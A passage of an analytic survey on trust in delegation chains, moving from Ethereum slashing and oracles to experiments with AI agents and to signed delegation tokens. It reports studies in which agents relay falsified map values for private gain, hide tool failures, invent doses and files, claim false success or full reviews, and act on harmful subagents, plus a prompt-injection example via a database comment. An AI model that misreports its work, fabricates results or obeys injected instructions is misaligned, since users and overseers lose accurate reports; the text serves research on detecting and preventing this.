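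The penalty for an isolated contradiction does not grow with the profit from it, so before A relies on B's deposit, A needs to know how much B could gain from a single lie.

### Silence and censorship

A validator that does not vote cannot sign contradictory votes. Ethereum does charge validators for missing votes, whatever the reason, but according to eth2book this costs only about 0.08 ether over 36 days in normal conditions. If validators with more than a third of the deposits stop voting, no checkpoint can become final. The charges then rise steeply, but A still has to wait.

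The relays faced the same ambiguity after the 2023 attack. A dishonest validator could request a block so late that the validator missed its turn, and still see the block's contents. The relays began refusing requests made more than two seconds into a turn, but honest validators then missed their turns too, so the relays extended the limit to three seconds. Flashbots called honest and malicious late validators "indistinguishable".

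Censorship leaves no contradiction either, because a validator that omits C's payment to A from its block still signs only one block. Buterin and Griffith concede that attackers who fully control which blocks appear can stop all further checkpoints from becoming final. Such attackers could also omit the evidence against themselves. Buterin and Griffith expect honest validators to notice the omissions and switch to another branch, but they offer only an informal argument.

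### The oracle problem

Programs on Ethereum can hold money and pay it out under fixed conditions, but they cannot look up anything outside the ledger. A program that depends on a market price needs someone, called an *oracle*, to report that price.

Suppose a program lends up to half the value of whatever a borrower deposits. C deposits 1,000 tokens that are worth 1 dollar each, but the oracle reports a price of 10 dollars. The program values the tokens at 10,000 dollars and lends C 5,000. C keeps the loan and abandons the tokens, so the lenders lose 4,000 dollars.

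Every validator runs the program with the reported price, gets the same result and votes for the same block. Casper's two rules compare a validator's votes only with its other votes, not with facts outside the chain. No validator has signed contradictory votes, so none can be slashed, and the false price is now part of a final block.

The oracle could put down its own deposit, which it would lose if it sent one program a signed price of 10 dollars and another a signed price of 1 dollar at the same moment. If it falsely tells everyone 10 dollars, its signatures don't contradict each other, and someone has to find out the true price independently to show that it lied.

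As with reports on C's data, taking the median of several oracles fails if most of them copy the same source. For example, five of seven oracles might take the price from one small exchange, where C has pushed it up to 10 dollars with a few trades, while the other two check several exchanges and report 1 dollar. The median would be 10 dollars, and a rule that slashed every oracle far from it would take the deposits of the two that were right.

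## Experiments with AI agents that relay or report information

The theory of Byzantine faults allows for any behavior by an intermediary, but it does not predict how often one will send false reports. Researchers have begun to measure this for AI agents. In some experiments the agent has a reason to mislead, and in others it only has a task it cannot complete.

### A drone that relays a map

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones exploring a grid. Each cell has a hidden value of −1, 0, 1 or 2, and −1 marks a hazard. A coordinator can send messages only to the first drone, which is the second drone's only source of information. The second drone is therefore A, the first is B and the coordinator is C. All three are AI agents.

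Each round has four steps:

1. The coordinator chooses four cells and sends them to the first drone with their true values.
2. The first drone passes the cells on to the second, with a value for each.
3. The second drone picks a cell.
4. The first drone picks one of the remaining cells and reports both choices to the coordinator.

Both drones had the same instructions: maximise the team's total score first and, subject to that, their own.

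In eight runs of four rounds each, the first drone passed on 128 values, and 72 of them (56 per cent) were false. The share of false values ranged from 37.5 to 75 per cent across runs. The most common changes were from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2.

In one run that Huang and colleagues describe in detail, the first round went like this:

| Cell | True value | Value reported to the second drone | Picked by |
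|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | – |
| (0,2) | 1 | 2 | Second drone |
| (1,2) | 2 | 0 | First drone |
| (0,1) | −1 | −1 | – |

The second drone took the cell that supposedly held a 2 and got 1 point, which left the real 2 for the first drone. This happened in all four rounds, so the first drone finished with 8 points and the second with 4. If the reports had been honest, the second drone could have taken the 2 every time, and the scores would have been reversed. Either way, the team would have had 12 points, the most it could get. In this run, the false reports served the first drone's private goal without lowering the team's score, which is consistent with the order of its instructions.

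The experiment had no control in which the first drone had only the team goal, so it does not show how many of the 72 false values the private goal caused. Some might be copying errors, but random errors would hurt the first drone about as often as they helped it. In the detailed run, the first drone benefited in every round.

Huang and colleagues also do not name the model behind the drones. In other tests in the same paper they used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are old by the standards of late 2026. Results can vary greatly between models. In their simulated warehouse, a packing robot lost points while it was idle. Gemini 2.5 Flash took over another robot's job in nine of ten runs to avoid this, while GPT-4o mini never did. The 56 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often AI relays misreport in general.

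### What would have exposed the false values

If the coordinator had signed the values, the first drone could not have changed a 2 into a 0 undetected. The coordinator would need to sign all four cells and the round number as a single message; otherwise, the first drone could leave out the best cell or reuse an old list. The first drone could still withhold the whole list, but the second drone expects one every round and would notice.

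A direct link from the coordinator to the second drone would also work, even one too slow to carry the whole list. The coordinator could send a hash of the list, and the second drone could compare it with a hash of the version it received from the first. A link that opened only after the last round would still reveal the false values, but too late to change the second drone's choices.

Neither remedy helps if the first drone surveyed the cells itself and the coordinator does not know their values. The first drone can then sign a false value, and the coordinator has nothing to compare it with. Huang and colleagues motivate their experiment with such a case, in which a drone hides newly discovered hazards to protect its own score. The second drone would need a report from another observer or its own measurements, but in the experiment it had no way to check.

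Changing the order of choice would remove the motive in both cases. If the first drone chose first, it could take the 2 and would lose nothing by reporting honestly on the other cells. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend rules that make honest reporting worthwhile, because warnings in the instructions were often not enough in their tests. But a designer can write such rules only after working out what B would gain from a false report, which A often does not know.

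### Meaning lost between agents

An agent can also distort a message when it has no private goal. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had three agents turn a technical product report into an advertisement. The first, acting as an engineer, interpreted the report. The second wrote the advertisement from that interpretation, and the third polished it. The second and third agents saw only the previous agent's text.

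GPT-5 compared the final advertisement with the original report and scored the change in meaning from 1 (fully factual) to 10 (fabricated). A score of 4 to 6 means the advertisement left out important limitations, and 7 or 8 means it contained severe inaccuracies. The scores for the five products, averaged over three runs each, ranged from 5.67 to 7.33.

One report said that a phone's makers had tested its water resistance only in fresh water and that the phone was "not advised for beach or pool use". The engineer agent weakened this warning, writing that the phone's water resistance at beaches and pools "is not guaranteed". The second agent dropped the warning and claimed that the 10x digital zoom caused no loss of quality, although the original report called the zoom lossy. The third agent repeated the false claim about the zoom and recommended the phone to adventurers.

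All the runs together produced 61 distortions: 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations and 5 misrepresentations or fabrications. Omissions are a particular problem for trust reports because the rest of the report can still be true. B's summary of C's work might be accurate in every sentence but leave out the one reservation that mattered to A.

It is unclear how much of the drift came from the handoffs, because advertisements tend to exaggerate anyway. The experiment did not test how much one agent would exaggerate when writing an advertisement directly from the original report.

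Signatures are less useful here because they protect exact wording, which these agents were supposed to change. The last agent could attach the signed original so that readers could compare it with the final version. Huang and colleagues considered showing every agent all the earlier texts, but this would make the system much more expensive to run. Passing on only the list of limitations, word for word, might be cheaper.

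### Failures that agents do not report

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents admit that they could not do what a user asked. There was no attacker, and the instructions did not give the agents a private goal or encourage them to lie. The 200 tasks came from fields such as medicine, law and economics, and each contained one of five obstacles. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's final answer disclosed the problem.

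| Obstacle | Behaviour counted | Lowest of 11 models | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files is broken | Answers without reporting this | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Answers without reporting this | 55% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90% (Kimi K2) | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Silently uses the similar file | 2.5% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90% (GLM-4.5) | 53.6% |
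| There is no download tool | Does not report the failed download | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) | 72.0% |
| The file to download does not exist | Does not report the failed download | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) | 60.7% |

In one case, an agent searched for the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner. Its log recorded "Dose found: None", but the agent gave the user a specific dose.

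In the download tasks, agents sometimes wrote the missing file themselves and presented it as the real one. On average, they did this in 22 per cent of tasks when they had no download tool and in 45 per cent when the file did not exist. These figures exclude cases where the answer or the file contained any hint that the content was invented.

GPT-5 reported every nonexistent file, which Guo and colleagues attribute to training aimed at reducing deception. But it did not report the failure in 72.5 per cent of tasks where it had no download tool, or in 62.5 per cent of tasks where it could not read the file. An agent's honesty about one kind of failure is therefore weak evidence of its honesty about another.

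A signature would not have helped, because these agents were reporting on their own work. A needs evidence from a source other than B, such as the original error message. If the system that runs B's tools sent A a copy of that message, A could compare it with B's report, much as PeerReview's witnesses compare a node's inputs with its outputs.

### Instructions and report formats

Many of these tasks required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list. Guo and colleagues repeated some of them without that requirement, using three models that had done badly. The share of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95 to 72.5 per cent for Kimi K2, and from 87.5 to 52.5 per cent for GLM-4.5. A form that requires B to enter a quality score for C may likewise pressure B to give a score even if it has not checked C, unless B can answer "not checked".

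Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems also lowered the rates for the same three models, from 63.8 to 25 per cent, from 83.3 to 50 per cent and from 77.5 to 30 per cent. Guo and colleagues call these reductions limited, which seems too pessimistic for drops of 33 to 48 percentage points. Still, A could hardly rely on an agent that hides a quarter of its failures.

A later study, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), found a larger effect. Agents whose tools had failed stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that gave agents an explicit way to report failure cut this rate to about a tenth. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response was marked as a failure. When it was, the agents reported the failure honestly. The researchers also examined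 nine prompts from widely used agent software, and none included instructions for this situation.

This is encouraging for delegation chains, since C could mark failures in a separate status field and B's instructions could require B to pass that field on. A status field does not help if C fails without noticing or has a reason to hide the failure.

### Results from newer models

Guo and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) studied newer ones in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They reran each task's grading program and compared the result with the agent's claim of success. The following table covers 97 long professional tasks. A serious false claim is one where the agent reported success despite a concrete defect, such as a missing output file.

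| Model | Confirmed false claims of success | Serious ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 26 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 26 |

Sediqin and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 on a second set of tasks. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made fewer false claims than their predecessors, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though the improvement was statistically clear only for GPT-6.1 Sol. Even among runs that the benchmark had recorded as successful, 6 of 37 by GPT-6.1 Sol and 1 of 43 by Fable 5.1 contained serious false claims, but none of 47 by Opus 5.5 did.

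Agents may also exaggerate how thoroughly they checked something. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of the reports on these runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. If B's report on C rests on such a review, A should ask for a log of the files B opened.

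Having another AI model read an agent's log is a less reliable way to catch false reports than checking the agent's results directly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested AI judges on agents that claimed to have finished a task when they had not. On one set of tasks, the best judge scored 0.54 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The judges tended to treat long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success. The researchers could identify the false claims by checking the database that the agents were supposed to change.

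These newer results concern agents that report on their own work. They do not show how often a model from late 2026 would misreport in the first drone's position, where it passes on someone else's information and can gain by changing it.

### Is "deception" the right word?

Guo and colleagues call the behaviour they found "agentic upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide failures from their superiors. Their formal definition applies whenever the final report indicates success but the record of the agent's actions shows failure, and it does not mention intent. *MCAIR* (2026) compares the report with the record in nearly the same way but uses a more neutral term, "completion unfaithfulness".

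Other explanations do not involve an intent to deceive. Guo and colleagues suggest that training favours answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents may treat an error message as a minor glitch and carry on.

A false report can also be sincere. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) separates honesty from factual correctness, much as Christianson separates honesty from competence. Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows only that a report was false, not that the agent knew it was false.

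The word "deception" seems to fit the first drone best, because it had the true values and gained by changing them. The word is also defensible for the agent that recorded finding no dose and then supplied one. It fits poorly when an agent wrongly concludes that its program works.

Byzantine protocols work whatever B's intent, but the cause of false reports matters to a designer who wants fewer of them. Clearer instructions may be enough for an agent that mishandles error messages, but they are less likely to stop one that benefits from a false report.

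### Trusting a model because of its label

A can also err if it judges a report by its apparent source. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* with *orchestrators*, agents that assign work to other agents and decide whose answers to act on. Each orchestrator could consult four subagents. Three worked for the user, and one had a hidden risky goal, such as ignoring dangers or following an attacker's instructions.

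In most tests the orchestrator also saw a label giving each subagent's model, its performance tier, or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. These labels could be false. In one example, a user asked for help freeing disk space with a program that secretly deleted every cache directory. The orchestrator let a subagent run the program because the subagent was falsely labeled as a member of the orchestrator's own family. The orchestrator had another subagent check the work only after the deletion.

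The main results come from eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. They obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9 per cent of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6 per cent when the labels were reversed. The share of tasks in which the risky response determined the action taken rose less, from 18.1 to 25.3 per cent.

Mao and colleagues attribute the shift to the labels, but differences between the subagents may also have contributed. Each combination of label, risky goal and consultation rule appears only once per scenario, with a single set of subagents. In the published comparisons of true and false labels, the set of subagents changes along with the label.

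When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrators still acted on the risky one in 72 per cent of cases on average. In tasks where the orchestrator consulted all four subagents, the risk spread in 13.4 per cent of cases when the orchestrator changed its decision before the first action, and in 56.5 per cent when it changed its decision only afterwards.

Mao and colleagues then tried several defences with one orchestrator, MiniMax M3, in three software environments. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, although the harm at the end of the task rose slightly in two of the three environments. Assuring the orchestrator that the labels were genuine increased this harm in all three, and in one the harm score rose from 17.6 to 24.1. Such an assurance can establish which model a subagent runs on, but not whether its instructions are safe, and the risky subagents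 were real models with harmful instructions.

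## Experiments with groups of AI agents that contain faulty members

A could ask a group of agents instead of just one and act on the majority's answer. This would be safe as long as the honest members agree and outnumber the rest. Experiments on such groups have produced results that seem contradictory, largely because researchers define a faulty agent differently.

### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in groups of 4, 8 or 16 a random whole number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these starting numbers. It makes no difference to any agent which one the group chooses. In each round, every agent proposes a number, explains its choice to all the others, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B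 and Qwen3-14B, two small open models.

Without faulty agents, a short program could solve this problem in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number it sees. The language models reached a valid agreement in only 41.6 per cent of 600 such runs. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller in 15.8 per cent. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen.

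Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious made them agree less often. Groups of honest agents running on Qwen3-14B agreed in 75.4 per cent of runs without the warning and 59.1 per cent with it. The wording may partly explain the drop, because the prompt with the warning says in one place that all agents must propose the same number and in another that only the honest ones must. The agents also had to judge whether the honest agents had agreed, without knowing which ones were honest. A Byzantine protocol avoids this problem by specifying how many matching messages each node must wait for.

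Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. They instructed the malicious agents to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, and even one sharply reduced the success rate. It could not have done this by voting alone, since stopping a nine-player game takes only six votes and the honest agents had eight. The groups rarely settled on an invalid number and usually ran out of time, so the damage was mostly to liveness.

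These malicious agents had fewer options than a Byzantine node. They had to send the same message to everyone, so they could not equivocate, and they could not block other agents' messages. Berdoz and colleagues tested only one malicious strategy and one family of small models, so stronger models may well do better.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) confirms that prompted agents can fail to agree even when the group has the 3f + 1 members that the classical theory requires. The theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, but not that language models will follow one when they discuss a question freely. A designer can avoid this problem by having ordinary code exchange the votes and using the models only to decide how to vote.

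### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reported an apparently contrary result. Seven agents answered school mathematics questions and discussed their answers. Although six of the seven were supposedly malicious, the group got nine of ten questions right when every agent could talk to every other. Zheng and colleagues describe this as exceeding the classical bound, under which seven nodes can tolerate only two faults.

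However, nobody had told the six supposedly malicious agents to mislead anyone. They ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o mini, and their prompt was to be a helpful assistant and solve the problem step by step. Zheng and colleagues chose the ten questions because strong models tended to get them right and weak models wrong. Even so, the seven agents got 62.9 per cent of their answers right before any discussion, an average of 4.4 per question. With only one honest agent, most of the malicious agents' answers must have been correct.

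The group did less well on ten questions from XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. When all the agents could talk to each other, the group got eight of the ten questions right, although only 27.1 per cent of the initial answers were acceptable. It got two right when the agents formed a chain, and one when they could communicate only through a weak agent in the middle.

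These results are consistent with the theorem, which says that no protocol for 3f or fewer nodes can withstand every possible behaviour by f of them. A group may still withstand one particular behaviour, especially a mild one such as making unintentional mistakes. With six faulty agents out of seven, Lamport's two conditions also hold automatically, because the one honest agent has no other honest agent to disagree with.

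The task also differs from the Byzantine generals problem, in which a lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from messages that traitors may have changed. An agent can solve a mathematics problem by itself and check anyone else's solution, so it doesn't need to trust the others. This does not help an outsider who sees only the seven answers and cannot check them. If six agents really were malicious, they could agree on a false answer and outvote the one honest agent.

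Trust reports are usually more like the commander's order. An agent cannot determine by reasoning alone whether C invented a tenth of its records; it needs to examine the records or compare them with another source.

### Faking confidence

Zheng and colleagues also proposed giving more weight to confident agents. Under their rule, each agent first adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence.

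In one version, the agents state their confidence as a number from 0 to 1. In the other, a small classifier estimates it from the activity inside each agent's model. The classifier version got all ten questions right in both tasks and in every network, even though only one agent in seven started with the right answer. The stated-confidence version got nine or ten of the mathematics questions right, but only two to four of the XSTest questions.

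The rule that agents adopt a more confident neighbour's answer fails if an agent lies about its confidence. Suppose six agents correctly answer 42 with a confidence of 0.9, and a seventh answers 17 and claims a confidence of 1. All six then switch to 17 because the seventh claims more confidence. The classifier is not a reliable defence either, because an agent that controls its own computer can report any reading.

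In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on the version in which agents state their confidence. Most of their groups had four agents using a strong model, two using a weaker one, and one attacker that sent a weak model's answers with a claimed confidence of 1. In a harder test with problems from the HMMT mathematics competition, four agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and the other three were attackers.

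They compared the rule with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which agents ignore what others say about their own confidence. Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It uses its own model to score the answers it receives, as well as its own answer.
3. It discards up to F answers with the lowest scores, but only those that score below its own. F is the largest number of faulty neighbours it expects.
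4. It reconsiders its answer in light of those that remain.

The following results are for groups in which every agent could talk to every other:

| Test | Strong agents before the exchange | Group with confidence weighting | Group with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (GPT-4o mini) | 81% | 43% | 80% |
| Commonsense questions (GPT-5) | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | 74% | 0% | 77% |
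| HMMT-25 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% | 10% | 93% |

SAC prevented most of the damage, but the groups did about as well as a single strong agent would have alone. In the HMMT test, four of the seven agents started with the right answer, so a simple majority vote on the initial answers would have been right every time, and the exchange made the group slightly worse.

For networks with fewer links, Lee and colleagues require that, in any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Every agent then keeps at least one neighbour's answer after filtering, and the remaining links keep the network connected. A reliable agent also discards any answer it scored below all the reliable agents' answers.

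SAC offers a weaker guarantee than Byzantine agreement and does not promise that the honest agents will agree or be right. Lee and colleagues set F to 3 in groups of seven, whereas guaranteed agreement without signatures would require ten agents. They acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. They tested only attackers that repeated a weak model's answers, which may be easier to spot than a carefully argued falsehood. Six rounds among seven agents take 91 language model calls per question.

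### Separate evaluators

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) present DecentLLMs, a system that divides the work between two groups of agents. *Workers* answer a question independently, and *evaluators* score every answer on five criteria, such as whether it invents facts. The evaluators combine their scores with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score lists. DecentLLMs then gives the user the answer with the highest combined score.

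Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Jo and Park keep the classical assumptions. Agents sign their messages, network delays have a known limit, and a broadcast protocol prevents agents from sending different scores to different evaluators. Both groups must have an honest majority.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Jo and Park estimated scores of 64 and 50 for two methods in which the agents vote on one leader's answer. They did not run the voting methods in this test but assumed that these methods would select an answer ranked about a third or half of the way down the list, so the comparison depends heavily on that assumption.

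In a more detailed test on one question, a faulty worker inserted advertisements into its answer and changed some of the numbers. Faulty evaluators gave this answer full marks and all the others zero. The system chose an honest worker's answer when there were eight honest evaluators and six faulty ones, but chose the faulty worker's answer when there were seven faulty ones.

The honest evaluators still had a majority at that point. A majority keeps an ordinary median within the range of the honest scores, but that range can be wide if the honest evaluators disagree, so they have to be accurate as well as honest. In the published scores for this question, the honest evaluators gave one correct answer between 19 and 100 points. If seven faulty evaluators had given it zero, its ordinary median would have been 19. The honest evaluators gave the planted answer at most 39 points, and seven perfect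 scores would have raised its median to 39, above the correct answer's 19.

Most of the agents would have had little trouble rejecting the planted answer, because it contained advertisements. Plausible errors were harder to detect. One honest worker's incorrect answer scored 83 overall, higher than two of the correct answers.

### When no agent can work out the answer alone

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a trust report. They wrote 120 short stories in which characters move an object several times. Five agents each see only some of the moves, but together they have enough information to work out where the object ends up. The agents exchange testimony, discuss it for three rounds, and vote.

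In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and finally back to the pantry. Hannah and Lucas both see the last move, and both report it in the honest version of the experiment. In the deceptive version, Hannah claims that the turnip later went back to the bottle.

Yan and colleagues ran both versions of every story with groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 agents. When every agent was honest, at least three of the four agents not playing Hannah found the correct location in 72.5 per cent of runs. This fell to 14.2 per cent when the agent playing Hannah lied. About half of the failed runs in the deceptive version ended with a majority for the false location, and the rest ended with no decision.

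A Byzantine protocol would only have ensured that the other four agreed on what Hannah said, not that it was true.

Lucas gave the same truthful testimony in both versions, but in the deceptive one it had less influence than the lie. By the last round, the other three agents endorsed the liar's account of the location in 70.7 per cent of their statements and Lucas's in 25.4 per cent.

Lucas saw the turnip reach the pantry, but someone could have moved it later. An honest Hannah who had seen such a move would have said exactly what the lying Hannah said, so without another witness the best answer may have been "unknown". Invented moves were the most damaging of the three kinds of lie that Yan and colleagues tested, so some of the drop from 72.5 to 14.2 per cent probably reflects missing evidence rather than poor reasoning.

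False testimony continued to mislead the other agents after the agent that gave it had left. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the agent in Hannah's role left before the discussion began. The others reached a correct majority in 77.5 per cent of the stories when it had given no testimony, but in only about 31 per cent when it had given false testimony. By the last round, 273 honest agents were still citing the false testimony, and 197 of them accepted it.

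In another test, three observers with no evidence of their own joined the discussion. Groups reached a majority for the false location 90 per cent less often, but they also reached correct majorities less often, because more of them ended up undecided. This trade-off would suit A if paying for bad data would cost it more than delaying the payment.

Yan and colleagues recommend that designers separate first-hand evidence from repetition. If three agents say that the turnip is in the bottle and all three heard it from Hannah, the claim still has only one source. The agents could attach the original source to each claim, much as Dolev's relays record a message's route. This would have shown how little evidence supported Hannah's lie, though it would not have exposed it as a lie.

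### Voters that make the same mistakes

Agents can also be wrong together when nobody lies. If three voters are each wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, as with three disjoint routes. Now suppose that 5 per cent of questions mislead all three at once, and that the voters remain independent on the others. The probability of a wrong majority is then

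0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.077

or about 7.7 per cent. Adding voters soon stops helping:

| Voters | Wrong majority, independent errors | With a 5% chance that all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Part of the increase arises because the misleading questions also make each voter less accurate. If each voter's total error rate, including shared failures, stays at 10 per cent, the majority of three voters is wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time, which is still about twice the rate for independent voters.

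Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. Estimates of its reliability assumed that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

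In a million random tests, six of the programs never failed and the others were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed together.

As far as anyone knew, the students had not copied from each other, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined affected programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer also overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there.

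Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that several of the criticisms were inaccurate. They had tested only one problem, and had originally concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

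*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The agents used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs they wrote passed the entry test. Two or more of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

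Most of the failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Using different tools and languages did not prevent the mistake. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

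Voting still reduced failures: a single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three that took a majority vote failed on 131. More than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Voting did not help when two of the three programs had the shared mistake, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

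*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 per cent, which is 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the expected improvement.

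### Shared errors across language models

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers to ordinary questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions:

| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
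| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys contain mistakes. But a vote fails whatever the reason for the shared error. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when they were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing every voter with a more accurate model would therefore reduce each voter's mistakes, but the remaining mistakes would be more likely to coincide.

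Shared errors also affect systems in which one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The evaluators in DecentLLMs and the agents in SAC may have the same weakness, since both systems use models to judge other models' answers.

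Shared mistakes also count towards f, so if seven agents all run on the same model, one question that misleads it can make all seven faulty at once. Using different models makes this less likely, and a designer can measure how often particular models fail together before choosing them. But different models don't help if they all judge C's work from B's summary alone.

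## Signed delegation chains for AI agents

If agent A judges agent C's work from agent B's summary, A knows only what B chose to pass on. A would be better off with C's own output and proof of who produced and ordered it. Several designs from 2026 aim to provide these by having the parties sign a record at each step of a *delegation chain*, in which each agent hands part of a task and some of its authority to the next.

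### One task from user to tool

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides AI agent systems into five layers: the human user, the company that operates the agents, an orchestrator agent that plans the work, specialist agents, and the tools they call. Suppose a user, A, asks an orchestrator, B, for a market analysis. B hands the data cleaning to C, a specialist agent that belongs to another company. C reads the raw records from a sales database.

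A complete set of signed records, combining features of several designs, might look like this:

| Step | What the record contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| A asks B for the analysis | B may read sales and customer records and write reports until Friday | A |
| B hands the cleaning to C | C may read sales records until Thursday; hash of A's record | B, and in some designs C too |
| C queries the database | The query; hash of C's permission | C |
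| The database replies | Hash of the rows it returned | The database's operator |
| C returns the cleaned data | Hash of the data; hash of B's record | C's operator |
| B reports to A | Hash of the report, which gives a quality score of 0.87 | B's operator |

With these records, A can check that B gave C only part of B's authority and that nobody altered C's data set on the way. But all six signatures would still be valid if C had invented a tenth of the data set and B had never looked at it. To discover this, A would have to obtain the original rows, check them against the database's hash, and compare them with C's version.

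*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence of who an agent is, evidence that a request was permitted, and evidence of what the agent then did. The first two rows of the table show that C was permitted to read the sales records, but not that it read them all.

Permission also does not protect C from malicious instructions in the data it reads. Suppose someone has used a comment field in the database to tell any AI agent that reads it to leave out all returned goods. C may obey, even though its permission to read the database is still valid. This attack is known as *prompt injection*. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend tracking where content came from separately from who granted which authority.

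### Authority that can only shrink

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, designed a system for chains of agents in US federal agencies. Each handoff produces a *delegation token*, a signed record that names the two parties and lists the permitted actions, the purpose, the policies that apply and an expiry time. If σᵢ is the set of actions that token i permits, the next token must satisfy

σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ

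B, which may read sales and customer records, can therefore let C read sales records but cannot let it delete them. Each token must also keep all the original token's policies and may add more, for example when the task passes to another agency.

Like the entries in a PeerReview log, each token also contains the hash of the one before it. An investigator can follow the hashes from C's query back to A's original request.

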